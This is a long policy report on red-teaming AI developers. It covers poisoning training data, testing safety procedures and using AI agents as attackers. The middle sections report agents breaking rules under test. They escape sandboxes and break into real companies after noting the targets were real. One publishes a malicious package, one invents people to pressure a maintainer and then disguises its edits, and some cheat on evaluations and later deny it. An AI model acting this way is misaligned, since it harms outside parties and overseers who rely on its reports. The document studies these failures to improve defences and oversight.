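Someone who poisons public data can skip the first phase. In 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, which users could later exploit to get around the model's safeguards. But an attacker who poisons public data can't control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually requires inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters first.

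The government red-team programme that *AI Integrity* proposes has one component for each phase:

- **Infrastructure.** Teams from the US intelligence agencies would try to reach training data, computing clusters and development pipelines.
- **Machine learning.** Specialist security firms would receive some level of access at the start, then try to sabotage or subvert a model.

The split means that nobody has to find testers who are expert in both. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency red team simulated attacks on American military networks and critical infrastructure, using only publicly available tools. Its findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

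The programme would begin with a pilot at one or two volunteer companies, and another two or three would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that the government had designated as critical infrastructure or that held federal contracts above a threshold the proposal doesn't specify. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the participants.

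The design is weakest at the handover between its two components. If the intelligence team gains permission only to read the training data, but the specialists start with permission to change it, success in both exercises doesn't show that a complete attack would succeed. The programme could fix this by giving the specialists only the access that the intelligence team obtained. If the findings are classified, the engineers who have to repair a fault may not have clearance to read about it.

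### Attacking a copy of the training pipeline

*AI Integrity* recommends that the specialists attack test copies, such as isolated clusters and replica pipelines, to avoid harming real training runs. It concedes that the copies may not be realistic enough.

It also recommends that testers start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages in each later round. This would show how strong the defences must be before the defenders can stop an attack. The European "leg-up" works the other way, since the control team grants it only when the testers are stuck. Starting with full access suits a replica, because engineers can reset it between rounds. But testers will remember what they learned in earlier rounds, so the later rounds need new people to show what an outsider could do.

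Poisoning of pre-training data, the text a model learns from first, is the hardest case to test, and *AI Integrity* admits uncertainty about how to do it. The planted behaviour may disappear in later training, and if it doesn't, the company may have to restart the run. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that companies could partly solve this by taking small models through the whole training pipeline, some with poisoned data and some without. Small models may well understate the danger if larger ones are easier to poison.

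For a test at the hypothetical company, the specialists could train ten small models and give five of them a harmless backdoor, such as naming an invented flower whenever a prompt mentions an invented town. The company's auditors, who don't know which five, then examine all ten. Suppose they flag four of the five altered models and one of the five clean ones. That looks like a good result. But if attackers tamper with only 1 in 100 real training runs, and the auditors do equally well on those, the chance that a flagged run is really compromised is

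(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4 per cent.

The other 96 per cent of alarms would be false, and after a dozen false alarms engineers might stop investigating them. The company should therefore include clean models in the test. It should also repeat the test, because ten models give only rough rates.

**Data filters.** The control team can plant documents that the company's data filters ought to remove, a method *AI Integrity* calls canary testing. If the filters catch 99 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000. If they catch 99.9 per cent, the attacker has to plant 250,000, which is still a tiny part of a frontier model's training text. The control team would have to plant about 3,000 documents, and the filters would have to remove every one, to show that the filters catch at least 99.9 per cent of documents like them. The arithmetic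 is the same as for test messages to an agent.

An attacker may find a kind of document that the filters never catch. *AI Integrity* cites an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to identify the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the attack worked. The control team should keep a list of everything it planted and confirm that none of it reaches a real training run.

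An attacker may train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the real one. Developers can guard against this by computing the model file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the approved version's checksum. Testers can put a harmlessly altered model on a staging server and see whether the release system rejects it. Checksums are much less useful during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

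### Four tests of safety procedures

An attacker who wants a dangerous model released may only need to get around the procedure that would have stopped the release, without altering the model.

One way to test safety procedures is to stage a false emergency. A tester phones the engineer on duty, claims to be a senior manager and says that a safety filter is blocking a major customer's service. She asks him to turn the filter off for an hour. The control team has already arranged for the switch to affect only a test copy, so nobody is put at risk if he agrees. The testers record which checks he made, whether the second approver read the request and whether anybody turned the filter back on after the hour.

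Calling back on the listed number stops an impostor, but it does not help if the manager really is making the request. *AI Integrity* warns that senior leaders can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. To test for this, the control team can ask the chief executive to make the same request from her own account. If the engineer refuses the impostor but obeys the chief executive, the identity checks worked, but nothing else protects the filter.

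In one test, a volunteer tries to release a harmless model with one safety evaluation missing. She might mark the evaluation as "not applicable", use the process for urgent repairs or split the release into several small updates that need no review. Companies should test internal releases as well as public ones. Delaney and colleagues describe a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before it let staff use Mythos Preview. The review included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities. If a review has a time limit, the tester should find out whether the release goes ahead when nobody answers. If it does, an attacker could get a model released just by keeping the reviewers busy.

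A published safety procedure may still be inadequate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan describing how they review their safeguards when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan.

The control team changes one figure in the safety report on a discarded model, turning a clear failure into a pass, and sends the report through the usual review. Suppose the report contains 40 results and the reviewer compares four of them, chosen at random, with the raw logs. She has a 10 per cent chance of finding the change. If she instead checks the five results that could block the release, including the altered one, she is certain to find it unless someone has altered the logs too. A second round can test that case by changing both the report and the logs.

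Some attackers would weaken the evaluation, for example by removing the hardest questions, instead of changing the figures. Testers can do the same on the discarded model. If an AI system scores the answers or reviews the report, testers can also easily give it many altered versions. Delaney and colleagues want developers to disclose how much they use AI in decisions such as approving training runs and releases.

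To test the response to an alarm at night, a control team could trigger an alert at two in the morning on a Saturday. The alert, from a monitoring program, reports that someone has changed the scoring rule in a training run, in this case a small one on spare machines. The team measures how long it takes for a person to read the alert, and how long for someone with the authority to stop the run to make a decision. If the alert has to pass through four people, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of passing it on in time, it gets through 66 per cent of the time. With two people, this rises to 81 per cent.

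The person at the end of the chain may hesitate to stop a large run because a mistaken halt is expensive. A company can reduce that hesitation by deciding in advance that staff may halt a run without a more senior person's permission if a mistake would cost less than a set amount.

### What a tabletop exercise can cover

Testers can find many faults in a procedure without deceiving anyone. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through an invented incident step by step, without touching any systems. Majumdar and colleagues argue that managers, lawyers and risk staff should take part in red teaming, and a tabletop exercise suits them better than an intrusion.

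| Test | What a tabletop exercise can show | What only an unannounced test can show |
|---|---|---|
| False emergency | Who may switch off a safeguard, and whether the rules cover emergencies | Whether an engineer refuses under pressure |
| Skipped release check | Which exceptions exist, and whether silence counts as approval | Whether reviewers question a gap; a volunteer can try the software openly |
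| Altered result | Who is supposed to check the report against the logs | Whether anyone does |
| Alarm at night | Who may stop a run, and who decides if that person is away | How long it takes on an ordinary night |

The company should hold the tabletop exercise first. If it shows that only one person is allowed to stop a training run and that she is often unreachable on flights, the company doesn't need to wake staff at night to confirm the problem. An announced drill can then check the telephone numbers and let people practise stopping a run on spare machines. The company can reserve deception for testing how people act under pressure or when they are inattentive, which they can't reliably predict themselves. In a tabletop exercise, for example, almost everyone will say they would refuse the chief executive.

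After several unannounced test alarms, staff may assume the next alarm is also a test and lose an hour before responding to a real one. The rules should require staff to treat every alarm as real until the control team says otherwise, and someone on that team must be reachable by phone at all hours during a test. If an engineer halts an expensive run because of a test alarm, the company should bear the cost and thank the engineer.

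## Using AI agents as the attackers

A developer's network changes every day, but a human red team may attack it only once a year. AI agents can attack it between those exercises. An attacking agent is a language model that can run commands, use hacking software and work for hours without human help towards an objective, such as reading a marker file. A company can run as many copies as it can pay for and supervise.

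### Cheap attacks from many starting points

The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built to be attacked. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). A figure of 6 in 10 for Mythos also circulated in May, but Tech Jacks Solutions had not confirmed it with AISI (*UK AISI Appraisal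 Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*).

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

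| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, that would put its success rate on this network above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

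At $168 a run, a company could afford far more attacks by AI agents than by human testers. The 59 failed attacks needed to put an upper bound of 5 per cent on the success rate would cost about $10,000. However, copies of one model would probably overlook the same things, so their failures would not be independent. The $168 covers only the model's computing, not the people who supervise it and clean up afterwards.

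A better use of cheap runs is to vary the starting point. The head of security in the hypothetical engagement could start an agent from each of 20 accounts every week for about $3,400. If an engineer accidentally gave contractors access to the weights on a Monday, she could find out by the following Monday. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, described below, that it is moving towards something similar for its research systems, "continuous agentic red teaming", in which its own models keep trying to break the security rules that should always hold. AISI's engineers also used frontier models in July to look for badly configured parts of their own research platform.

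Agents still fail at many attacks on real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used products, but did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges. Irregular sells security tests, so it has some interest in showing that models are dangerous, though less in reporting what they can't do.

### What a simulated network leaves out

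Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security staff to read alerts, isolate servers or phone account owners. A 15-hour run would give a company's analysts plenty of time to do all three, although CISA's human testers went unnoticed for months. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026)).

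The range was also small and had no cloud services. It lacked a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature clashed with the simulation. These differences made the attack easier. But a simulated network also lacks some weaknesses of real ones, such as a former employee's password file left on a shared drive, and files like that helped CISA's team. Haigh thought the range might be more secure than many real company networks.

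The models also started in a better position than AISI intended. A mistake in the range's router let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they had no login. AISI calls this "a position of assumed compromise". Zero Energy therefore became an assumed-breach test by accident, and its results show little about whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

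A developer can fill the largest gap by sending an agent into its own network without telling the analysts, then measuring how long they take to notice. But the agent would be on live systems that are connected to other organisations, which have not agreed to a test.

### Agents that reached real organisations

In four cases that came to light in July 2026, agents under test attacked real targets outside their scope.

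| Whose test | Main cause | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, in an environment run by Irregular | Machines that should have been sealed off had internet access | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, in a review of old runs; the earliest case dated from April |
| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | The same kind of mistake, and a fictional target with a real domain's name | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July |
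| OpenAI's own | Agents looked for answers that would raise their scores | Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| AISI's | Open internet access, with no rules for its use | AISI's security monitoring, on 28 July |

**Anthropic and Irregular.** Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In six of those runs, Claude broke into a total of three real organisations, none of which is known to have noticed. Anthropic had reached two of the three when it published the review.

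Each run was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website's domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it found the real company online, extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real but did not stop.

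In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour until the library's security software removed it. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Before publishing the package, the model had written that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

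In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 agents a day could expect one to break into an outside system roughly every three and a half weeks. The true rate would depend on how often the company's agents could reach such systems, and Anthropic's total does not show how many of its runs could.

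OpenAI had a similar case in Irregular's environment, where a model attacked a real website that shared its name with the fictional target, then used credentials it found to operate the site (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular told OpenAI about the case two days after Anthropic had told Irregular about the cases involving Anthropic's models. Irregular has also reported related incidents involving other developers' models.

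OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but on 8 July some got online through an unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then searched Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, for solutions to their tasks.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol.

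OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it should not have, and leaving messages for other agents. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package service. They rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

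Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' conduct only from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June decision to let the tests continue.

**AISI.** In the fourth case, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

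An agent running Mythos 5 carried out the most serious sequence of actions. It proposed malicious code for a real open-source project, then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

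Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks.

Unusual data leaving AISI's systems set off its alarm three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

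In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed another case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

### How often agents break the rules

Incidents show what can happen but are a poor guide to how often it does, so AISI has measured the frequency in simulations. In July it reported that every model it had tested sometimes cheated on cyber evaluations, meaning that the model took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating, so a control team can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

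In September, AISI tested for attacks like the one on the open-source project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the share of runs in which each model completed an out-of-scope attack on simulated outside software:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack | Chance of at least one in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | |
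| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 97% |

The last column assumes that runs are independent. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. It warns that a model may behave differently if it detects a simulation, so the rates on a live network could be higher or lower.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on outside targets.

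By contrast, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may respect a boundary in one situation and ignore it in another. GPT-6 Astra's result in OpenAI's test is therefore not enough evidence on its own for a company choosing an agent.

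The head of security could run her own trial on a copy of her network, with decoy suppliers and decoy staff just outside the scope. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent leaves the scope in fewer than 1 in 100 runs, she would need 299 runs without a violation. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, and she would need to repeat them each time the model or its instructions changed.

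### Competing explanations

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of model training. The models relied on what their instructions said about the internet and kept to their assigned task. Anthropic notes that the newest model stopped on its own, but cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

A sealed environment would have prevented all three break-ins, but the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs after writing that its target was real. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real maintainer even though it had been told nothing false about internet access. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real.

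OpenAI puts more of the blame on training, during which some of its models had earned rewards for completing tasks in unintended ways, including by breaking into parts of their environment. This behaviour became more common as training went on. OpenAI also blames the agents' persistence combined with impossible tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to join in.

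AISI found the same pattern in a weaker form. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible within the scope. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

If a company's defences are good, an agent told to reach the weights may have no permitted way to do it, and agents seem most likely to try unpermitted methods in that situation. The instructions should therefore treat "no route found" as a complete and acceptable result, and the control team should cap the length of each run. Both measures make the agent less like a persistent attacker, so the control team may want human testers to imitate that persistence instead.

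The safeguards on public products would also help. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it gives customers. But its products also have filters that block dangerous cyber tasks, including many that a red team needs an agent to perform. A company that removes these filters to get a capable attacker should keep the other safeguards.

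### Rules for agent testers

Human testers work under a written agreement and could lose their careers or go to prison if they break it. An agent has no such reason to comply, so its limits have to hold even if it tries to break them.

**Network limits.** Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had clearly listed what was in scope. Such a list is worth writing, but AISI's September results show that it isn't enough. Everything an agent sends should pass through a gateway that allows only approved addresses and can't be reconfigured by the agent. OpenAI's agents escaped through a shared service that could fetch files from the internet, so engineers need to check every service an agent can reach as well as the agent's own connection. Before every test, an engineer should try to reach an outside website from the agent's machine. In a simulated network,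 fictional companies should have web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register.

Agents should not send messages, open accounts or publish code unless a member of the control team has approved that specific action. If the test includes phishing, the agent can draft the emails and a person can decide whether to send each one. The emails should go only to staff on an agreed list, which should never include open-source maintainers or suppliers' employees without their consent.

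Only a named person should be able to approve an agent's request. The software that runs the agent should block the requested action until that person answers, so that silence or an automatic reply can't count as approval.

**Live supervision.** Anthropic found its earliest case about three months late because nobody was reading the logs during the runs. OpenAI has since expanded software that reads its models' written reasoning and actions. The software is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a problem in another 30. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted it more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it made the estimate knowing what to look for. A response within an hour would still have been too slow for the malicious package that 15 systems ran. It is therefore safer to require approval for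 actions that can't be undone than to rely on alerts.

The supervisors also have to watch the load on live systems. In early July, the volume of agent activity took down OpenAI's package service. A similar outage in a training cluster could halt an expensive run, so the control team should limit how many agents work at once and how many requests they can make.

A stop control should let one person halt every copy of the agent, cut its network connection and cancel its credentials at once, without the agent's cooperation. OpenAI had to assemble much of this during the incident. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down the last copy of the research model's family on 29 July, nine days after they began. OpenAI is now working on ending tests automatically if the staff on call don't respond, which would be a sensible default for any unattended test.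 The control team should try the stop control on a harmless run first, and keep a list of everything the agents create so that later agents can't reuse it.

**Liability.** A test may involve the developer, a testing firm and the company that made the attacking model. In the Irregular cases, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. Their contract should have said who had to check, who would tell an outsider that an agent had broken in, how quickly, and who would pay for the damage. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good way to find faults but doesn't commit it to paying compensation. OpenAI's August list of what to review with its testers includes scope, monitoring, stop conditions and notification, but not liability.

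The contract can't bind the victim, who never signed it and may make a claim against any of the three companies. Before the first run, the head of security should therefore ask her insurer whether her policy covers damage an agent does to someone else's network.

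## Who runs the tests, what is disclosed and whether faults are fixed

An insurer or a board member who reads a test report will want to know who carried out the attack. The head of security in the hypothetical engagement could use her own staff, hire a firm or ask a government agency.

| | Internal team | Commercial firm | Government team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the company | Knows the systems and the people from the start | Learns during the contract, unless the client hands over documents | Learns during the test, unless the company hands over documents |
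| Independence | Often reports to managers whose work it tests | The client pays, and decides whether to hire it again | Doesn't need the company's money, but the state has its own interests |
| Intelligence on real adversaries | Public reports, purchased studies and the company's own incidents | Public reports, and what it has seen at other clients | Classified reports as well |
| Authority to attack | The company's own systems and rooms | What the contract covers | For a private company, normally its consent |
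| Usual length | Continuous | Two or three months | Up to eight months in published cases |

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, looked at several providers' websites. It reports that Microsoft and Google have in-house red teams that test their overall security, and that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outsiders to test their networks in some cases.

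An internal team can start immediately, but it tends to share the engineers' assumptions. If everyone in the company believes an old cluster is switched off, the internal team may never attack it. A commercial firm is less likely to make that mistake, but a developer that wants a reassuring report can pick a lenient firm.

Gekker and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from financial auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law of 2002, limits the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for red teaming would stop a firm from both testing a developer's defences and advising on them. Gekker and colleagues also suggest changing assessors regularly and letting the government make spot checks. A strict ban on combining testing and advice would be hard to follow at first, because few firms can attack an AI developer well and some sell several services. Irregular,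 for example, offers red teaming, security assessments and audits. A developer could at least have its board choose the testers, rather than the head of security, whose work they judge.

### The case for government testers, and the objections

Gekker and colleagues write that a developer can usually buy a test that imitates an OC3 attacker, and sometimes an OC4 one, but that no commercial service can fully imitate OC5. Government teams could come closer. Mitch and colleagues explain that some use classified intelligence to copy the methods of states such as China and Russia. They also have experience with isolated networks that hold secrets, and they already test defence contractors and infrastructure operators for free.

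An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them, using previously unknown software flaws, break-ins, social engineering and insiders' credentials. Companies would have to repair critical faults quickly. The essay doesn't specify what legal authority the agencies would have to attack a private American company.

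A shortage of experts may limit how often developers can be tested. Quarterly exercises at five developers would come to 20 a year, and if each lasted the full quarter, they would occupy five teams full-time. One eight-month exercise a year at each developer would need a little over three teams and would better imitate a patient attacker. Even that many teams may be hard to staff. Mitch and colleagues report that US government red teams struggle to recruit and keep staff, that demand for them across the Defense Department is high, and that CISA lost red-team staff after government efficiency reviews in early 2025.

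Developers may fear that testing will expose their trade secrets and their customers' private data. They may also worry that a bad result will bring more regulation, a reasonable concern if the agency that runs the test also writes the rules. Mitch and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on the scope and on who will see the findings. There is some precedent for cooperation in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which reports that deeper access made government red-teamers more effective. But that work concerned safeguards on Anthropic's models, and a developer may be less willing to let a government into its network.

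**Conflicts of interest.** Governments buy AI systems and may want access to the most capable ones. An intelligence agency also has a reason to hide part of what it learns. If it tells the company about a previously unknown flaw it used to get in, the vendor will probably repair the flaw, and the agency will no longer be able to use it against foreign targets. The agreement should state whether the agency must disclose every flaw it uses. If not, the agency should at least tell the company which machine it entered through the flaw, so that the company can strengthen the next barrier.

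**Secrecy.** Engineers without clearance cannot read classified findings, which would be a problem in the government programme that *AI Integrity* proposes. Mitch and colleagues discuss two ways to share intelligence more widely: the government can clear some of a developer's staff, or it can write "tearlines", summaries that leave out how it obtained the information. A commercial team could then imitate a real state's methods without government testers. The summaries would have to improve, though. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can get for themselves, and too little information that would help executives decide what to defend against.

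As a first step, Mitch and colleagues suggest purple teaming with government testers, which would build trust but wouldn't test the defenders by surprise.

Gekker and colleagues think continuous testing may be worth more than occasional exercises. Their model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. Anthropic has promised something similar for AI and has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments can support "embedded" outside evaluators. Its announcement mentions access to models and internal information, but not permission to attack the company. A resident evaluator could still help a red team by checking that managers hadn't excluded their weakest systems from the test.

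For most developers, it would make sense for internal staff to test all year and a commercial firm to mount a full attack annually. Government teams could then concentrate on the barriers meant to stop state attackers.

### What developers promise and what they report

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies as they stood in December 2025. Eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights. In the passages on weight security that METR quotes, only Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere mention having anyone attack their defences. Microsoft's wording is the closest to threat emulation. For high-risk models, the company promises security red teaming that simulates the people likely to try to steal the weights, with outside testers "where appropriate".

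The table lists passages from five developers next to incidents described earlier. "Not stated" means only that the information is missing from the passages METR quotes, which leave out parts of some policies, including the details of OpenAI's security practices.

| Company | Promise or claim about its own security | Staff and buildings in the tests | How often | What incidents have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
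| Anthropic | Independent tests by expert red-teamers | "Broadly scoped", without detail | "Periodic" | Outsiders reached a restricted model through a contractor's access |
| OpenAI | "Auditing and transparency" for models with High capability | Not stated | Not stated | Filters stopped a phishing campaign; agents escaped from a test environment |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels in line with RAND's; no test named | Not stated | Not stated | A Google engineer copied confidential files for almost a year |
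| Meta | Limited access and protection against hacking; no test named | Not stated | Not stated | LLaMA leaked soon after Meta shared it with approved researchers |
| xAI | Standards "sufficient" to stop a motivated non-state thief; no test named | Not stated | Not stated | Someone changed Grok's instructions without approval |

None of these passages reports the result of an attack the company commissioned. xAI comes closest to claiming a result, but the quoted passage offers no evidence that anyone tested the claim. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes an attack by an elite outside team. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's levels as goals but expects the specific measures to change, so its reference to RAND may not commit it to such an attack.

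Anthropic has rewritten its policy since METR quoted it, and now publishes goals with target dates. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It recently added goals for the physical security of data centres. It also wants central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and AI systems would search these records for signs of misconduct or intrusion.

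Outsiders can check whether Anthropic announces success on time, but they can't see the full roadmap. Anthropic says it redacted parts to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and a supervising trust receive the complete version.

The roadmap also reports some finished work. Anthropic built small, isolated environments to find out how much extreme security would slow its researchers down, though it gave less attention to physical protection. It also began to sign all the output its models produce internally, so it can check which weights produced it. Anthropic has found one harmless fault through these signatures. This work doesn't show how the company would fare against an intruder.

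Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a completed goal called "World-class internal red-teaming", which concerned ways to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons. An automated system competed with people who had submitted attacks for a reward. It beat the best human attack in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, taking one or two days where the reward programme had taken weeks or months. Despite its name, the goal involved no attacks on Anthropic's offices or network, but the announcement shows that a company can publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the time taken without explaining how any attack worked.

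*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other risky industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

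The scores cover risk management in general and depend on what companies wrote down, so a developer with excellent secret tests could still score badly. But Stelling and colleagues' complaint about wording applies to security tests too. Phrases such as "as appropriate" leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its promise. For example, if Anthropic had two red-team tests in 2025 and none in 2026, it could perhaps still call them "periodic".

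### Whether the rules demand an attack

An audit usually checks that a protective measure exists and that staff follow the procedure, while a red team tests whether the measure would stop an attacker. For example, an auditor might have passed the intrusion alarm that GAO found permanently red.

| Rule | Force | What it asks for | Attack or audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Commitment 6 | Companies choose whether to sign; signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Adequate protection of models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life | The commitment names neither and leaves the methods to its detailed measures |
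| California's SB 53 | Law | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and alteration | Neither, in the clause on weight security |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | An audit |

The Associated Press reported the accord's contents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, so it covers every developer in the previous table. An external auditor could commission a red team, but a company could also satisfy an auditor with documents and interviews.

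SB 53 could make a voluntary promise enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer might therefore be fined for skipping an annual outside red-team test that it had promised, but not if it had never promised one. This gives company lawyers a reason to remove precise commitments. A law could avoid this by setting a minimum, such as one outside test a year.

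Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible systems of rules for AI developers, based on seven existing American ones in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The first would require new legislation and would let the government run its own penetration tests, but it does not include a red team. The second would apply to developers that sell to the federal government, and the third to members of an industry scheme. Both would rely on automated scans and outside audits, because demanding rules might deter companies from joining.

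Gekker and colleagues also warn that companies tend to optimise for whatever an assessor measures. They want research into whether different assessors reach the same result at the same company, and whether companies that score well later suffer fewer incidents. Without that evidence, a regulator can't know whether a required test is worth its cost.

### Budgets, deadlines and rewards

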